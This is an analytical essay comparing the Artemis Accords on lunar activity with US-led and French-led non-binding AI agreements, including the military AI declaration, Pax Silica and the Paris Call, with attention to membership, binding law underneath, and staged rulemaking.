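# The Artemis Accords as a model for governing AI through coalitions and non-binding agreements

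## What the Artemis Accords say and how states join them

The Artemis Accords are a short, non-binding set of principles for civil activity on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. They take their name from the Artemis programme, the American-led effort to return astronauts to the Moon. NASA and the US Department of State drafted them, and eight states signed them on 13 October 2020. By late October 2026, 78 states had signed. The United States has since gathered states around non-binding declarations on artificial intelligence, and the Accords are an earlier example of this approach, with six years of practice behind them.

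The Accords are what lawyers call soft law, meaning written rules or principles that states accept without taking on a legal obligation. A government that signs them makes a political commitment, and breaking it has political consequences but no legal ones. The Accords also began as a club, a group whose members get a benefit they can withhold from outsiders. That benefit was a place in the Artemis programme.

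### The treaties underneath

Space already had binding law in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs publishes the text in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space and gives them free access to every area of the Moon. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, bars states from claiming territory in space by declaring sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article IX requires each party to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the others. A state with reason to believe that its planned activity would cause potentially harmful interference with another's peaceful work must consult before it proceeds, and a state that fears interference may request a consultation.

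The treaty does not define harmful interference, and it has no provision on whether a state or a company may dig up lunar ice and keep it. The United Nations tried to settle the question of resources in the Moon Agreement of 1979, which came out of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), a body that works by consensus. Nelson (2020), in *The Artemis Accords and the Future of International Space Law*, explains that the agreement declares the Moon's natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to set up an international regime for extracting them. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy (2023), in *The Artemis Accords*, counted eighteen parties in March 2023, none of them a space-faring nation; Saudi Arabia had given notice of withdrawal that January. The United States never signed, and by Nelson's account COPUOS had produced no treaty in the four decades after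 the Moon Agreement.

### The thirteen sections

*The Artemis Accords* (NASA, 2020) is the seven-page text that states sign. Section 1 limits it to civil activities conducted by the signatories' space agencies, which excludes military missions and companies acting on their own behalf. Under Section 2, signatories cooperate through separate agreements between governments or agencies. Those agreements should refer to the Accords, and they cover liability, intellectual property, and the transfer of goods and technical data. Each signatory also commits to take appropriate steps so that entities acting on its behalf, such as contractors, comply.

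Much of what the Accords say is familiar. Signatories affirm that their joint work should be exclusively peaceful (Section 3), and they commit to publicise their space policies and exploration plans (Section 4). They will make reasonable efforts to use common technical standards for things like fuel storage, landing structures and power (Section 5), help astronauts in distress (Section 6) and settle which of them registers a jointly flown spacecraft (Section 7). Section 8 covers sharing scientific data openly and exempts private operations unless a signatory has commissioned them. Signatories also say they intend to preserve historic landing sites and artefacts (Section 9), and they commit to plan for the safe disposal of spacecraft and to limit new debris (Section 12).

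Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy report a classification of the Accords in which only the heritage section is essentially new. The sections on interoperability, resources and safety zones are classified as claimed refinements of existing rules, and most of the rest as restatements of them. Nelson gives the debris section more weight because there was no binding international law on space debris, so signatories committed to significantly more than before.

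Under Section 1, the Accords "represent a political commitment to the principles described herein". Section 13 makes them "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter, under which UN members register their treaties. The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, requires both registration under Article 102 and ratification by each state that signs it. The Accords have no ratification procedure, court, secretariat or withdrawal clause. To review how they are carrying out the principles, signatories commit only to consult each other periodically. The wording of the provisions also varies in strength. Signatories "commit" to some things, "intend" or "plan" others, and merely "note" that using space resources can benefit humankind.

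### Resources and safety zones

In Section 10 the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which Article II of the treaty forbids. Nelson reads this as a compromise that states only a negative. The sentence does not declare all mining lawful, and the word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that a particular mine could amount to a claim to territory, for instance if its operator closed off a whole crater. The signatories add that extraction should comply with the treaty, that they will inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists when they extract resources, and that they intend to bring their experience to the talks in COPUOS.

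The United States held this position before the Accords. A 2015 US statute entitles American citizens to own and sell resources they recover in space, and in April 2020 President Trump ordered the government to encourage international support for such recovery. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates, both among the first eight signatories, had passed similar laws. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article II allows this reading.

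Section 11 turns due regard into a procedure. Lunar dust is very abrasive and flies up easily, so one mission's landing or digging can wreck another's equipment. A signatory planning an operation therefore works out a safety zone, the area in which its normal work, or an accident, "could reasonably cause harmful interference". The text sets no radius, but the zone's size should suit the operation, rest on commonly accepted scientific and engineering principles, and change as the work changes. The signatory should promptly notify the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General when it establishes, alters or ends a zone, and it must explain the basis for the zone to any signatory that asks.

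Other signatories commit to respect reasonable safety zones by giving notice and coordinating before they operate inside one. The holder gains no right to exclude them, since all signatories also commit to respect free access to every area of the Moon. The zone ends when the operation does. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy trace the idea to the 2019 work of an expert group on space resources in The Hague. They compare it with the law of the sea, under which a state may declare a 500-metre zone around an offshore installation, but object that the lunar version has no fixed size. An operation that ran for thirty years would also keep its zone for that long, which starts to resemble holding territory by use.

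### Two missions at one ice deposit

Suppose state A has signed the Accords and its space agency sets up a drill beside an ice deposit near the lunar south pole. State B has not signed but is a party to the Outer Space Treaty, and it plans to land at the same deposit some months later. A's engineers calculate that a lander touching down within a kilometre of the drill would blast dust across it.

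Under the Accords, A declares a safety zone of about that size, notifies the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General, and reports that it is extracting ice. A also commits to coordinate with "any relevant actor", a phrase broad enough to include B. The treaty requires A to show due regard for B's interests and allow B free access to the area.

B has not signed the Accords, so they do not oblige it to recognise the zone or give the notice that a signatory would give. But the treaty still requires B to consult before landing if it has reason to believe that the landing would cause potentially harmful interference. A's announcement therefore has some effect on B, because B can hardly claim not to know about a zone whose location A has sent to the United Nations.

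If B refuses to talk and lands 300 metres from the drill, it breaks no promise in the Accords. A can make a legal claim that B violated Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, and Article VII makes B liable for damage its lander causes. But the treaty sets up no court, so A would have to press the claim through diplomacy. B could also have complied with Article IX by consulting A, disagreeing and landing anyway, because the article requires states to consult but not to reach agreement.

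If A declares a ten-kilometre safety zone, declines to explain it and orders B to keep away, A breaks a political commitment. Other signatories can complain at their consultations, and the United States could withhold new joint work, but nobody has a legal claim under the Accords. B, which has not signed the Accords, has a legal claim under the Outer Space Treaty, because A has denied it free access and arguably appropriated the ground.

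If B had signed, it would have committed to give notice and coordinate before landing inside A's zone. The Accords give A this extra assurance only from other signatories. China and Russia, which lead a rival Moon base programme called the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS), have not signed.

### How the United States wrote the text

Mike Gold of NASA and Gabriel Swiney, a State Department lawyer, first sketched the idea for the Accords on a napkin during an international flight. That story comes from *Happy Birthday Artemis Accords*, a 2025 essay by an international lawyer who respects Swiney but dislikes the Accords. *Space Diplomacy and the Artemis Accords* (Riordan, Machoň and Csajková, 2023) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on policy documents and eight interviews, five with US officials and three with experts on space policy and law.

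Staff at NASA and the State Department drafted the text between late November 2019 and mid-May 2020. They needed clearance before showing it to foreign governments, through the C-175 process, in which the State Department makes sure that no agency with a stake in a negotiation objects to it. Clearance came in record time. Riordan and colleagues attribute this mostly to support from the National Space Council, a White House body that the vice president chairs, and to officials who already knew and trusted each other. The drafters could not speak publicly in the meantime, so the first news came from a leak in early May 2020, when Reuters reported a coming "pact for moon mining". Nelson records that the head of the Russian space agency compared the plan to the invasion of Iraq. NASA announced the Accords on 15 May and published a summary, and five months of bilateral talks followed.

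The Americans deliberately kept the draft out of COPUOS, where discussion of lunar activity involving private companies was moving slowly. They took it instead to like-minded space agencies, some of which had already worked with NASA on the Gateway, a project to build a station in lunar orbit. Years of multilateral talks, including those on the space sustainability guidelines that COPUOS adopted in 2019, had given the Americans a fair idea of what wording partners would accept.

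How much the partner countries changed the text is hard to establish. A State Department official told Riordan and colleagues that the United States incorporated other countries' ideas and wrote "new versions of the text" until those countries were willing to sign. *Happy Birthday Artemis Accords* describes a document that the United States drafted alone and then presented to a few invited partners behind closed doors. The two accounts are compatible, but outsiders cannot weigh them with much confidence because no drafting record is public and Riordan and colleagues interviewed nobody who had negotiated for a partner government.

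### What signatories get

The first partners had to sign the Accords to take part in Artemis. The official whom Riordan and colleagues interviewed described the principles and the programme as going "hand in hand". *Happy Birthday Artemis Accords* describes the condition more critically, as a choice between accepting the American interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty and staying out. The United States could impose this condition because it controlled something the others wanted and could not easily build themselves. Signing did not guarantee a role, and each signatory still had to negotiate its own agreement with NASA.

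That bargain explains why Japan, Canada or Italy signed much better than it explains why Angola, Uruguay or the Dominican Republic did, since these three may never contribute to a lunar mission. According to *Happy Birthday Artemis Accords*, Swiney recalled that NASA and the State Department were pleasantly surprised when countries began asking to sign and to have a ceremony. Some were looking for a way into the programme. Others wanted to send a political signal, and the timing of some signings supports this. India signed in June 2023 during its prime minister's state visit to Washington, and Morocco signed in April 2026 during the US deputy secretary of state's visit to Rabat.

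Joining also lets a state take part in the signatories' meetings, held alongside large space conferences, on how to apply the principles. When Morocco joined, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman promised that citizens from "every Artemis nation" would play a pivotal role in the lunar effort. He did not specify any missions or seats, so the promise's value to a state without a space programme is still speculative.

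A state joins the Accords by submitting its signature to the US government, and the text requires neither a fee nor any spending. Some governments have sent the head of their space agency to sign, and others have sent a foreign minister. National law can add a step. Latvia passed legislation in October 2025 to allow its government to sign, according to *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal*, a report on the news site SpacePolicyOnline. Latvia signed the following April.

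| Year | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | 9 |
| 2021 | 5 | 14 |
| 2022 | 9 | 23 |
| 2023 | 10 | 33 |
| 2024 | 19 | 52 |
| 2025 | 7 | 59 |
| 2026, to 28 October | 19 | 78 |

Ukraine joined the original eight signatories within a month. The fiftieth signature came in December 2024, when Panama and Austria joined on the same day (NASA, 2024). The pace slowed in 2025 but picked up again in 2026. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino all signed within one week that September, bringing the total to 76 (NASA, 2026). Uzbekistan signed next, and NASA (2026) welcomed Vietnam as the 78th signatory on 28 October.

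Leading space powers have also joined since the first signatures. Nelson, writing two months after those signatures, noted the absence of France, Germany and India, and all three had signed by September 2023. It is doubtful whether China could join, even though Section 13 opens the Accords to "any State". A 2011 US law, the Wolf Amendment, restricts NASA's dealings with China. When reporters asked about Chinese participation in 2020, Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, replied that the law prohibited the agency from engaging China on bilateral activities.

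## US-led AI declarations and coalitions compared with the Accords

The United States has led two efforts on AI that resemble the Accords in form. The Political Declaration of 2023 sets out good practice for military use of AI. Pax Silica, which began in December 2025, is a coalition of governments that want secure supplies of the chips, minerals and energy needed for AI. In both cases the United States proposed a short, non-binding text and gathered signatures outside the United Nations. France took a similar approach in November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the United States has not signed. None of the three texts mentions the Artemis Accords, so this comparison is based on reading the documents side by side.

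### The Political Declaration on military AI

American officials unveiled the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague. The first version listed 12 best practices, and a State Department official invited all states to join, according to the news story *Responsible use of AI in the military?*. By November the list had been cut to 10. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan hosts the final two-page text.

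Under the declaration's ten measures, states should review their military AI for compliance with international law, and senior officials should oversee the systems whose failure would matter most. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use. Armed forces should test it rigorously for that use throughout its life, train the people who operate it, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and intelligence software as well as weapons. Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon, and Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war.

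Each measure is something states "should" do. A second list sets out what endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, make their endorsement public, release appropriate information about implementation, keep talking to each other, and promote the measures to everyone else. These states may also refine the measures or add new ones.

Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration neither adds to nor changes any state's legal obligations. But binding law underlies it, much as the Outer Space Treaty underlies the Accords. The fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict, which are not specific to AI, are customary law and apply to every state, whether or not it has endorsed the declaration.

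As with the Accords, the United States was also asking other countries to adopt practices that it had largely accepted for itself. The measure on unintended bias comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and NATO had already adopted a very similar one. Steene and Jenks illustrate the measure on senior oversight with the reviews that a Pentagon directive already required for autonomous weapons.

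The declaration provides for less disclosure than the Accords, which call for notice of every safety zone. It does not call for notice when a state fields an AI system, and each government decides what information is "appropriate" to release. Even the measure on auditing concerns only a state's own defence personnel. If an endorsing state gave its army a target-recognition system that the army expected to use in fog but nobody had tested in fog, the state would be breaking a political commitment, but its allies might never find out.

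There were 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023, and within two weeks 45 governments had joined the United States. Wang, in the South China Morning Post, named Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them and noted China's absence. By March 2024 there were 54 endorsing states, a total the Accords did not reach until their fifth year. One likely reason for this speed is that many early endorsers were NATO members with similar principles already in place.

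That month the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, records 161 participants from 60 countries. They planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair.

The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. The text has no expiry date or withdrawal procedure, so the endorsements formally remain in place. But the dialogue was an American project and can continue only if a government is willing to convene it.

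The administration's conduct at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) gives some indication of its attitude. These summits produce their own statements, which are separate from the Political Declaration, although the United States unveiled the Declaration at the first summit. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a modest text at the earlier summits. At the 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the statement, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

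The A Coruña text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, and robust testing and training. Most of these subjects also appear in the Political Declaration, so the United States declined to sign a non-binding text similar to one it had promoted. Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. An adviser to the process said that some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The refusal did not withdraw the United States from its own declaration, but it suggests that the current administration has little interest in this kind of agreement on military AI.

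### Pax Silica

The administration has focused on supply chains instead. On 12 December 2025, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed a declaration at a summit in Washington. The Korea Times (2025) described the aim as a "trusted" supply chain for AI and critical minerals, as Washington tried to counter China's influence in both.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about 500 words long and sets no quantities, deadlines or procedures. Signatories affirm a shared interest in reliable supply chains and encourage partnerships across the "stack", meaning every layer of industry that AI depends on, from mines and power to chips, data centres and software. They want to reduce excessive dependencies, respond to dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also say they "will endeavor" to give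 trusted partners access to the whole stack.

The wording of the Pax Silica declaration may have changed after the launch. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduced a version with a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. The Lithuanian copy lacks that paragraph, perhaps to make the text easier for other governments to sign.

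Reports differ on who belongs to Pax Silica, partly because some count governments that attended but did not sign. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders in its analysis *Pax Silica*, but Fortune (2025) listed both as non-signatories that took part in the first discussions. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD were guests.

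Qatar became Pax Silica's eighth signatory in January 2026, according to MeriTalk's report on the State Department's announcement, and India joined in February. Ten more countries signed around a second summit in June. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF, put the total at 25 by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the total depends on how those two are counted.

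A separate statement on "AI opportunity", which 35 countries signed at the June summit, adds to the confusion. A country could sign it without joining Pax Silica. The statement does concern how governments treat AI itself, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

Pax Silica governs access to supplies and has no rules on model safety. Its declaration mentions advanced models once, in a list of supply-chain layers that also includes minerals refining and transport. It describes "trustworthy systems" as essential to security and prosperity but does not define them. A company in a member country could buy chips through a partnership the coalition arranged and train a model that can help people break into power grids. If the chips came from approved suppliers and the company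 guarded the model against theft, it would have done everything the declaration calls for. The declaration has no provision for testing the model, disclosing what it can do or delaying its release.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second, more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) is based on the State Department's release, which uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

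The new text describes two categories of assets that all its signatories should protect. The first is sensitive technology, which covers goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories commit to work together to protect both and to enforce their national policies more strongly.

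The declaration also proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains, and the security and resilience of AI. The last group could in principle take up the behaviour of models, but the declaration's definitions focus on theft, sabotage and hostile control. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text does not itself create tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, so its effect depends on what the participants decide later.

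This text gave Pax Silica an inner circle, which the Accords lack because all 78 signatories accepted the same document. For example, the Netherlands, whose company ASML has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, was not among the ten in San Francisco, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member in June.

### The Paris Call

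The Paris Call deals with AI safety and security, which Pax Silica leaves out. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed the first day's signatories as six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The call remained open to new endorsements, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It named nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which was on the first list.

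Even the wording was not settled. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch copy and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

Signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The framework should focus particularly on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the loss of human control. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments also commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers.

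Developers separately commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to implementing ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decide when to allow it. The wording on serious incidents is softer. Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

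Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

### The agreements side by side

| | Artemis Accords | Political Declaration | Pax Silica | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted or led it | NASA and the US State Department | United States, with allies and partners | US State Department | France hosted |
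| Signatories | 78 states (October 2026) | 54 states (March 2024) | 25 (August 2026); ten for the San Francisco text | Nine states and nine companies (10 November 2026) |
| Who may join | Any state | Any state | No rule in the text; in practice, partners that Washington trusts | States, companies and civil society organisations |
| What membership buys | At first, eligibility for the Artemis programme; also a place at signatories' meetings | A part in meetings and working groups | Better prospects of access to chips and other AI technology, with no guarantee | A part in shaping common evaluation methods |
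| Conduct asked for | Openness, notice of safety zones, coordination, limits on debris | Legal review, testing, training, senior oversight, ability to switch systems off | Diversified supply, investment screening, protection of technology | Evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting |
| Follow-up | Periodic consultations | Plenary in 2024 and three planned working groups | Summits; five proposed working groups | Planned evaluation framework and public repository |
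| Binding law underneath | Outer Space Treaty | Law of armed conflict, none of it specific to AI | The text cites none | The text cites none, and relies on national authorities |

The last row matters most for those who stay outside. The Outer Space Treaty binds its parties even if they have not signed the Accords, and China's armed forces must obey the law of armed conflict whether or not China endorses the Political Declaration. The Paris Call cites no treaty that its signatories could invoke in the same way against outsiders. If Google, which has made no promise under the Call, trained a dangerous model without a shutdown mechanism, a government that wanted to object would have to rely on its own national law.

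Only Pax Silica and the Accords in their early years are clubs in the strict sense. Pax Silica's members include the makers of most of the world's advanced chip technology, and they can favour each other when supplies run short. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes "allies", which would get priority in a disruption, from "clients", which can buy what they need in ordinary times on terms set by Washington. The exclusion is only partial, since the United States authorised sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved customers in China in the same month that Pax Silica launched. Membership of Pax Silica, like membership of the Accords, gives no entitlement.

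The other two agreements offer few benefits that could be withheld from non-members. People from 60 countries attended the Political Declaration's first plenary when only 54 states had endorsed it, so at least six countries took part without endorsing it. The Paris Call's repository will be open to the public, so a developer that never signed could use the test methods in it.

Countries got the benefit of the early Accords by accepting their rules, but the AI agreements separate benefits from rules. Pax Silica offers members access to chips without setting requirements for how they build or test their models. Countries and companies that join the Political Declaration or the Paris Call are asked to test carefully, but they gain almost nothing they could not get by staying out.

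## The case for starting with a coalition

The Americans who wrote the Artemis Accords kept them out of the United Nations and made them non-binding mainly to save time. Mike Gold, one of their originators, said at an anniversary event in December 2025 that he and his colleagues wanted states to be able to join without the political and procedural work of ratifying a treaty, according to the host's summary, Meridian's *Celebrating Five Years of the Artemis Accords*. Amit Kshatriya of NASA added that launch rates and mission designs change too quickly for a slower process. Nearly all the speakers were current or former officials or industry figures, so the summary is a good record of the supporters' case but not an independent test of it.

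The record supports the claim that coalitions can move faster. The Accords gained 78 signatories in about six years, while the Moon Agreement had 18 parties after more than four decades. Signing the Accords is a much smaller commitment than ratifying a treaty, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Still, the Accords are harder to block. A single member can hold up a text in COPUOS, whereas a state that dislikes the Accords can only decline to sign them.

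The United States now makes many of its international agreements non-binding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) counts more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements and more than 800 joint statements. The government kept no central record, so the researchers examined 82 agencies and offices, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments that were slow to respond. The paper names the Accords as one of the more ambitious recent examples.

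The number of formal non-binding agreements in the researchers' data rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. By 2016 the yearly total of non-binding agreements of both kinds was beginning to overtake that of binding executive agreements, even though the data included all of the binding agreements and only some of the non-binding ones. Agencies are less likely to have digitised their older records, which could exaggerate the growth. But nearly all the American officials the researchers interviewed, and all but one of the foreign experts they surveyed, also reported an increase.

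Presidents like these agreements because they can make them on almost any subject without asking Congress. When a House committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Foreign agencies often use non-binding agreements for similar reasons. An official at the US nuclear regulator told the researchers that her counterparts in Canada, Australia and India, which have all joined the Accords, can sign only non-binding arrangements on their own authority.

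Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that a non-binding promise is usually less credible than a binding one, but they think this matters least when the parties want the same outcome and only need to coordinate. Safety zones largely fit this case, because neither of two neighbouring lunar missions gains from sandblasting the other. Some AI commitments also fit, such as a shared format for publishing test results. A promise to hold back a profitable model while a rival finishes its own does not fit, because each side would do better by breaking the promise if the other kept it.

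### Writing rules in stages

In the 1960s and 1970s, the negotiators of the UN space treaties wrote broad principles for activities that mostly hadn't begun. Lawyers call this anticipatory regulation. It can produce a good general framework, but it settles technical or economic details poorly because the drafters have to guess. For example, the mining regime that the Moon Agreement called for was never created.

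Signatories of the Artemis Accords accept minimal rules now on heritage sites, resources and safety zones, and say they will use their experience to help develop fuller international rules later. This resembles adaptive governance, an idea from environmental management in which people revise the rules as they learn how a system behaves. The Hague expert group on space resources had recommended the same step-by-step method, and much of the Accords matches its proposals.

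A treaty that fixed the size of safety zones today would have to rely on estimates of how far landings spread dust, and amending it could take years. Under the Accords, a state can declare a one-kilometre zone, measure how far dust travels at the next landing, and then change the zone and notify other states. After several landings, negotiators at COPUOS could base a general rule on the measurements.

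This approach depends on the later stages happening. The Hague group also proposed an international registry, a voluntary fund for sharing benefits and a choice of ways to settle disputes, and the Accords include none of these. The states that reach the Moon first will also supply most of the experience, which gives them strong influence over later rules.

### How practice can change the reading of a treaty

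Non-binding commitments can still affect binding law. Under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters take account of "subsequent practice", which is what the parties do when they apply a treaty, if that conduct establishes their agreement about what the treaty means.

The signatories of the Accords have already said that extracting space resources need not breach Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Some of them could then mine ice on the Moon, report it to the United Nations and maintain that the mining is lawful. The other parties to the treaty might agree, or stay silent when they could be expected to object. If all the parties came to accept this reading, it would become an authoritative interpretation of Article II without anyone amending the treaty.

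That outcome is a long way off. The parties to the Outer Space Treaty have to agree, not just the signatories of the Accords, and Russia has publicly objected. The parties' conduct also has to show that agreement, and mining on the Moon has not begun.

Article 32 allows interpreters to use practice that only some parties share, but only as a supplementary aid. Such practice carries more weight if it is clear, specific and often repeated. The Accords carried little weight with eight signatories in 2020 and carry more now with 78. Their provisions on safety zones are more likely to have an effect than the sentence on resources, because they describe particular conduct, such as giving notice and ending the zone when the work ends.

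Fidler wrote *The Artemis Accords and the Next Generation of Outer Space Governance* in 2020, before any state had signed the Accords. He expected NASA's agreements with its partners to serve as evidence of international support for the American position on space resources. He also thought the principles would become a reference point for missions outside the Artemis programme, including China's.

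Of the AI agreements, only the Political Declaration could plausibly work this way, by influencing how states apply the law of armed conflict when armies use AI.

### The route back to the United Nations

The signatories pledged to bring their experience with the Accords to COPUOS, and supporters cite this pledge in response to the charge that the United States bypassed the committee. Meridian reported that Valda Vikmanis, director of the State Department's Office of Space Affairs, also defended Section 10 at the anniversary event. She said it had cleared up misunderstandings and opened a debate on resource extraction among all UN member states, including those outside the Accords.

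COPUOS has taken up both subjects on which the Accords go furthest. Its legal subcommittee set up a working group in 2021 to draft recommended principles on space resources, and in 2024 the full committee created an action team on consultation about lunar activities. China and Russia, the two most important states outside the Accords, are members of COPUOS and so are included in these talks. It is hard to say how much credit the Accords deserve, since the American and Luxembourg mining laws had already made resources a subject of debate. The UN bodies also still need consensus to reach decisions. But the coalition at least did not end universal talks.

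### Support from three administrations

The Accords have survived two changes of president. The first Trump administration launched them. Early in the Biden administration, a reporter's question about the future of Artemis prompted a discussion inside the government about whether to continue. The government decided to continue, and states have kept signing under Biden and in Trump's second term.

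Speakers at the anniversary event attributed this continuity to the many American interests the Accords serve, some of which have little to do with the Moon. Hungary signed before important talks with Washington about Ukraine. The Philippines and Malaysia signed at the White House's direct request during a summit of Southeast Asian states. The Accords' usefulness to the United States probably explains their continuity better than their non-binding form does. The Political Declaration on military AI is also non-binding, and its future became doubtful once the administration that promoted it left office.

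### AI coalitions as a first step

The main advocates of AI coalitions make several arguments similar to those made about space, though they do not present the Accords as their model. They disagree on whether the coalition should lead to global rules or replace them.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, wants the Political Declaration to lead to wider rules. *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (Kahn, 2024) treats the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a type of arrangement that Cold War rivals used to avoid starting a war by mistake. An AI system that passed its tests might still malfunction in the field, and an adversary could take the malfunction for an attack. Both the malfunction and the misreading become less likely if armed forces test their systems properly and are open about their policies.

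Kahn also argues that the declaration fills a gap, because UN talks since 2013 have focused on lethal autonomous weapons, while armies also use AI for intelligence, planning and logistics. By January 2024 the declaration had 49 endorsers from all five UN regional groups, including Singapore and Malawi. But Kahn insists that it cannot be the only step. Cold War measures such as the Washington–Moscow hotline and advance notice of large troop movements worked because they reinforced each other, and she wants follow-up meetings, continued UN work and a separate commitment from nuclear powers on human control of nuclear decisions. One weakness of the comparison is that the hotline connected the two main rivals, while China has not endorsed the declaration.

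*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar sequence in its plan for an international AI agency. The plan starts with evaluations of frontier models and a network of national AI safety institutes, then adds safeguards agreed through the AI summits, and then monitoring of compliance and trial inspections of data centres.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed something closer to a club. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), a supportive commentary, quotes the main passages of his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would first secure a lead in AI by scaling up quickly and denying authoritarian rivals access to chips and the equipment to make them. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, while offering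 the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer.

By June 2026, Amodei had set out a more detailed plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips freely with each other, coordinate their safety standards and reject the use of AI for repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit others that met its standards, and "ideally, the entire world would eventually join". This plan is closer to the original Accords than Pax Silica is, because to get the benefits, members would have to accept rules on how they use AI.

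Amodei also argues for writing rules in stages, though he applies the argument to national law. He treats voluntary measures and disclosure as preparation for binding law. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's dangers would take, so Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, including mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of an unsafe model.

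Others also think democracies should get ahead first. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urge the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. Anthropic argued in a set of 2028 scenarios, published in May 2026, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States has kept its lead in computing power. The company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the export controls it recommends. The plan also depends on China responding to exclusion by bargaining, but China could instead put more effort into making its own chips.

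### AI coalitions in place of global rules

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who launched Pax Silica, has a different aim. In a talk at the Hudson Institute in January 2026, he argued that America's opponents were turning supply chains into weapons and using dependency "as a leash". His remedy is for countries that trust each other to build the chain together. By his estimate, Pax Silica's members and participants have about 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity, enough to discuss among themselves how to increase production and limit dependency.

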